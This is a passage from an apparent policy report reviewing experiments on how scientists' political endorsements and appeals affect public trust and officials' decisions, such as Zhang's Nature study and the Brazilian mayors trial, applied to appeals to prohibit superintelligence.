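*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on scientific institutions and politics. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told a random half of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020, and told the rest about the journal's new design. Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement reduced belief that *Nature* gives well-informed advice by 0.85 standard deviations. If ratings were normally distributed, the average Trump supporter who was told of the endorsement rated the journal's advice lower than did about 80 per cent of the Trump supporters who were not told.

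The loss of trust also changed what people did. Zhang let participants choose a source for articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of Covid-19. In the control group, 37 per cent of Trump supporters chose *Nature*, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who knew of the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell too, but much less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' responses hardly changed, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement altered anyone's opinion of the candidates.

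Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin reran Zhang's analysis on his data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and got the same results with trivial exceptions. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three new experiments with 6,281 people, covering several journals and the 2020 and 2024 elections. Trust fell again, mostly among moderates and conservatives. All these experiments made people read about an endorsement that many would never have noticed, so they show how such news can affect a reader, not how much trust the journals actually lost.

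Scientists seem to lose less credibility by supporting a policy than by supporting a candidate. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist, who reported a finding, called for action on climate change or backed a particular measure. His credibility fell noticeably only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. An appeal to prohibit superintelligence resembles these posts more than it resembles *Nature*'s endorsement of a candidate. But the difference between backing a policy and backing a candidate can shrink as an issue becomes partisan. Trump called the threat from AI a "hoax" in September 2026, so some of his supporters may now hear such an appeal as an attack on him.

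An appeal may also weaken scientists' influence as advisers. *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, by Roger Pielke, a political scientist and long-standing critic of partisan science, gives an example. In 2006 Pielke asked Frank Press, who had led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why it never studied Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence. Press said that about 60 per cent of the academy's members had signed a petition against the plan, and he believed politicians would have dismissed any report as biased. The example rests on one man's memory of events two decades earlier, and the academy might have stayed out of the dispute anyway. But a national academy that declared an emergency over AI would face the same risk if its government later wanted neutral advice.

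There is less evidence on which experts people believe. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025), in *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, surveyed 7,800 Americans and found that liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, though the size of the gap depended on the scientists' occupation. They also tried five ways of raising conservatives' trust, and none worked. Organisers of AI appeals have recruited signers from both parties, presumably to avoid this problem, but nobody seems to have tested whether a signature from a conservative such as Steve Bannon makes a warning about superintelligence more convincing to Republicans.

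### How officials respond to evidence

The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). In one, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued large studies more than small ones but, on average, did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

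In the other experiment, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors at a national convention to a short session on research showing that people are more likely to pay their taxes if the town sends them a reminder letter. Each mayor left with a printed summary. According to Columbia Business School, where Hjort worked, attending made a municipality 33 per cent more likely to be sending reminders 15 to 24 months later. That is a rise of 10 percentage points, from about 30 per cent. On this report's scale, it counts as a lasting change in what governments do, and because the mayors were chosen at random, there is little doubt that the session caused it.

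Other studies of officials are less encouraging. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, in "How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?" (2023), found that officials at development workshops responded more when results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. In Denmark, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave local politicians figures comparing public and private providers of services. The politicians often misread figures that contradicted their views, and more evidence made them rely more on those views. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 73 trials in 30 American cities, mostly of better-worded letters and messages to residents. The cities had run the trials themselves but adopted the new version after only 27 per cent of them. The strength of the results hardly predicted which versions they adopted. They were much more likely to keep a change to a letter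 they already sent than to start sending a new one.

Pereira, Perez and colleagues tested something closer to an appeal in *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate*. In April 2021 an Oxford research programme emailed nearly 22,000 local politicians in the United States and five European countries, inviting them to an online seminar on cutting carbon emissions. About 5,300 opened the invitation. Some invitations came from a climate scientist and others from a fellow councillor. Overall, the scientist attracted more interest, although the researchers had expected politicians to prefer the councillor. In the United States the councillor did better, mainly because Republicans responded less to the scientist.

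A follow-up email asked the politicians to join a UN campaign for towns that promise to reach net zero. The scientist's name made no difference to how many clicked on the link, and clicking is a much smaller step than making the promise. The expert therefore affected the politicians' attention but not their political commitment, at least for a brief email.

The same invitations also varied in whether they stressed long-term or short-term benefits. The long-term version drew slightly fewer clicks, mostly because of the American politicians. Some American politicians were also told how many of their own voters supported climate measures. This did not raise their interest on average, but it made them respond more to local opinion. For every five points of extra local support, their chance of clicking rose by nine points compared with politicians who had not seen the figures. Enclosing a credible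 poll from the official's own district may therefore help an appeal.

### Science in American policy documents

Experts who write to legislators also face parties that read different research. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from think tanks with a clear political leaning. The share of documents citing at least one scientific paper grew from less than 20 per cent in 1995 to more than 35 per cent in 2020. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones.

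Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 12 to 13 per cent if party made no difference, since most papers are cited just once and so could not appear in both. The gap remained when both sides wrote about the same subject. In reports on the minimum wage, two think tanks cited 62 papers between them, but only one paper was cited by both. The left-leaning think tank mostly cited work on who gains from a higher wage, and the other cited work on job losses.

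Trust in scientists also differs by party. Northwestern University's *Science is used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025) reports a survey of 3,500 American political figures and public servants, in which 96 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to provide unbiased knowledge.

These counts are an imperfect measure of uptake, the second level of effect. Many of the committee documents are hearing transcripts that include witness statements, so a citation may show only that the majority party invited a witness who cites research. A legislator can also cite a paper to defend a decision already made.

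Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, looked at the papers that both parties do cite. These tend to be older and far better known among scientists, and think tank reports that use them receive about 37 per cent more citations in later policy documents. It is unclear from this whether shared evidence makes a report more influential or whether better reports use better evidence. The findings are still discouraging for people who warn about AI. Computer science papers are cited by both parties at only about a quarter of the rate expected if party made no difference, and people warning about a new system cannot wait ten years for their papers to become well known.

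### Reminder letters and unprecedented dangers

The Brazilian result concerns a policy that is easy to adopt, so it doesn't show that governments generally act on good evidence. A reminder letter costs little more than the postage, and a mayor can send it without asking another government. It brings in money within the year, few voters or companies will organise against it, and the town can stop if it fails.

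Trials had also shown that the letters work. Researchers could send them to some taxpayers but not others and compare how many paid. They can't run such a trial on human extinction, because there is only one world and so no control group. The officials in Brazil gave more weight to larger samples, and by that standard an official should give little weight to any estimate of a danger that has never occurred. Experts instead have to ask officials to trust arguments based on models, near misses and comparisons with other dangers. Success would also be hard to recognise, since a world in which a treaty prevented a catastrophe could look the same as one in which the danger was never real.

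The results from Brazil are more relevant to smaller measures that an appeal might include. For example, a health ministry could try two ways of getting laboratories to report accidents and compare the number of reports. An AI regulator could do the same for reports of break-ins by AI agents. Researchers could also test an appeal directly by sending it to a random half of a parliament's members and recording who later raises the subject or sponsors a bill. This would provide good evidence of the appeal's effect on attention and official language, and possibly on votes, but would not show whether the bill made extinction less likely.
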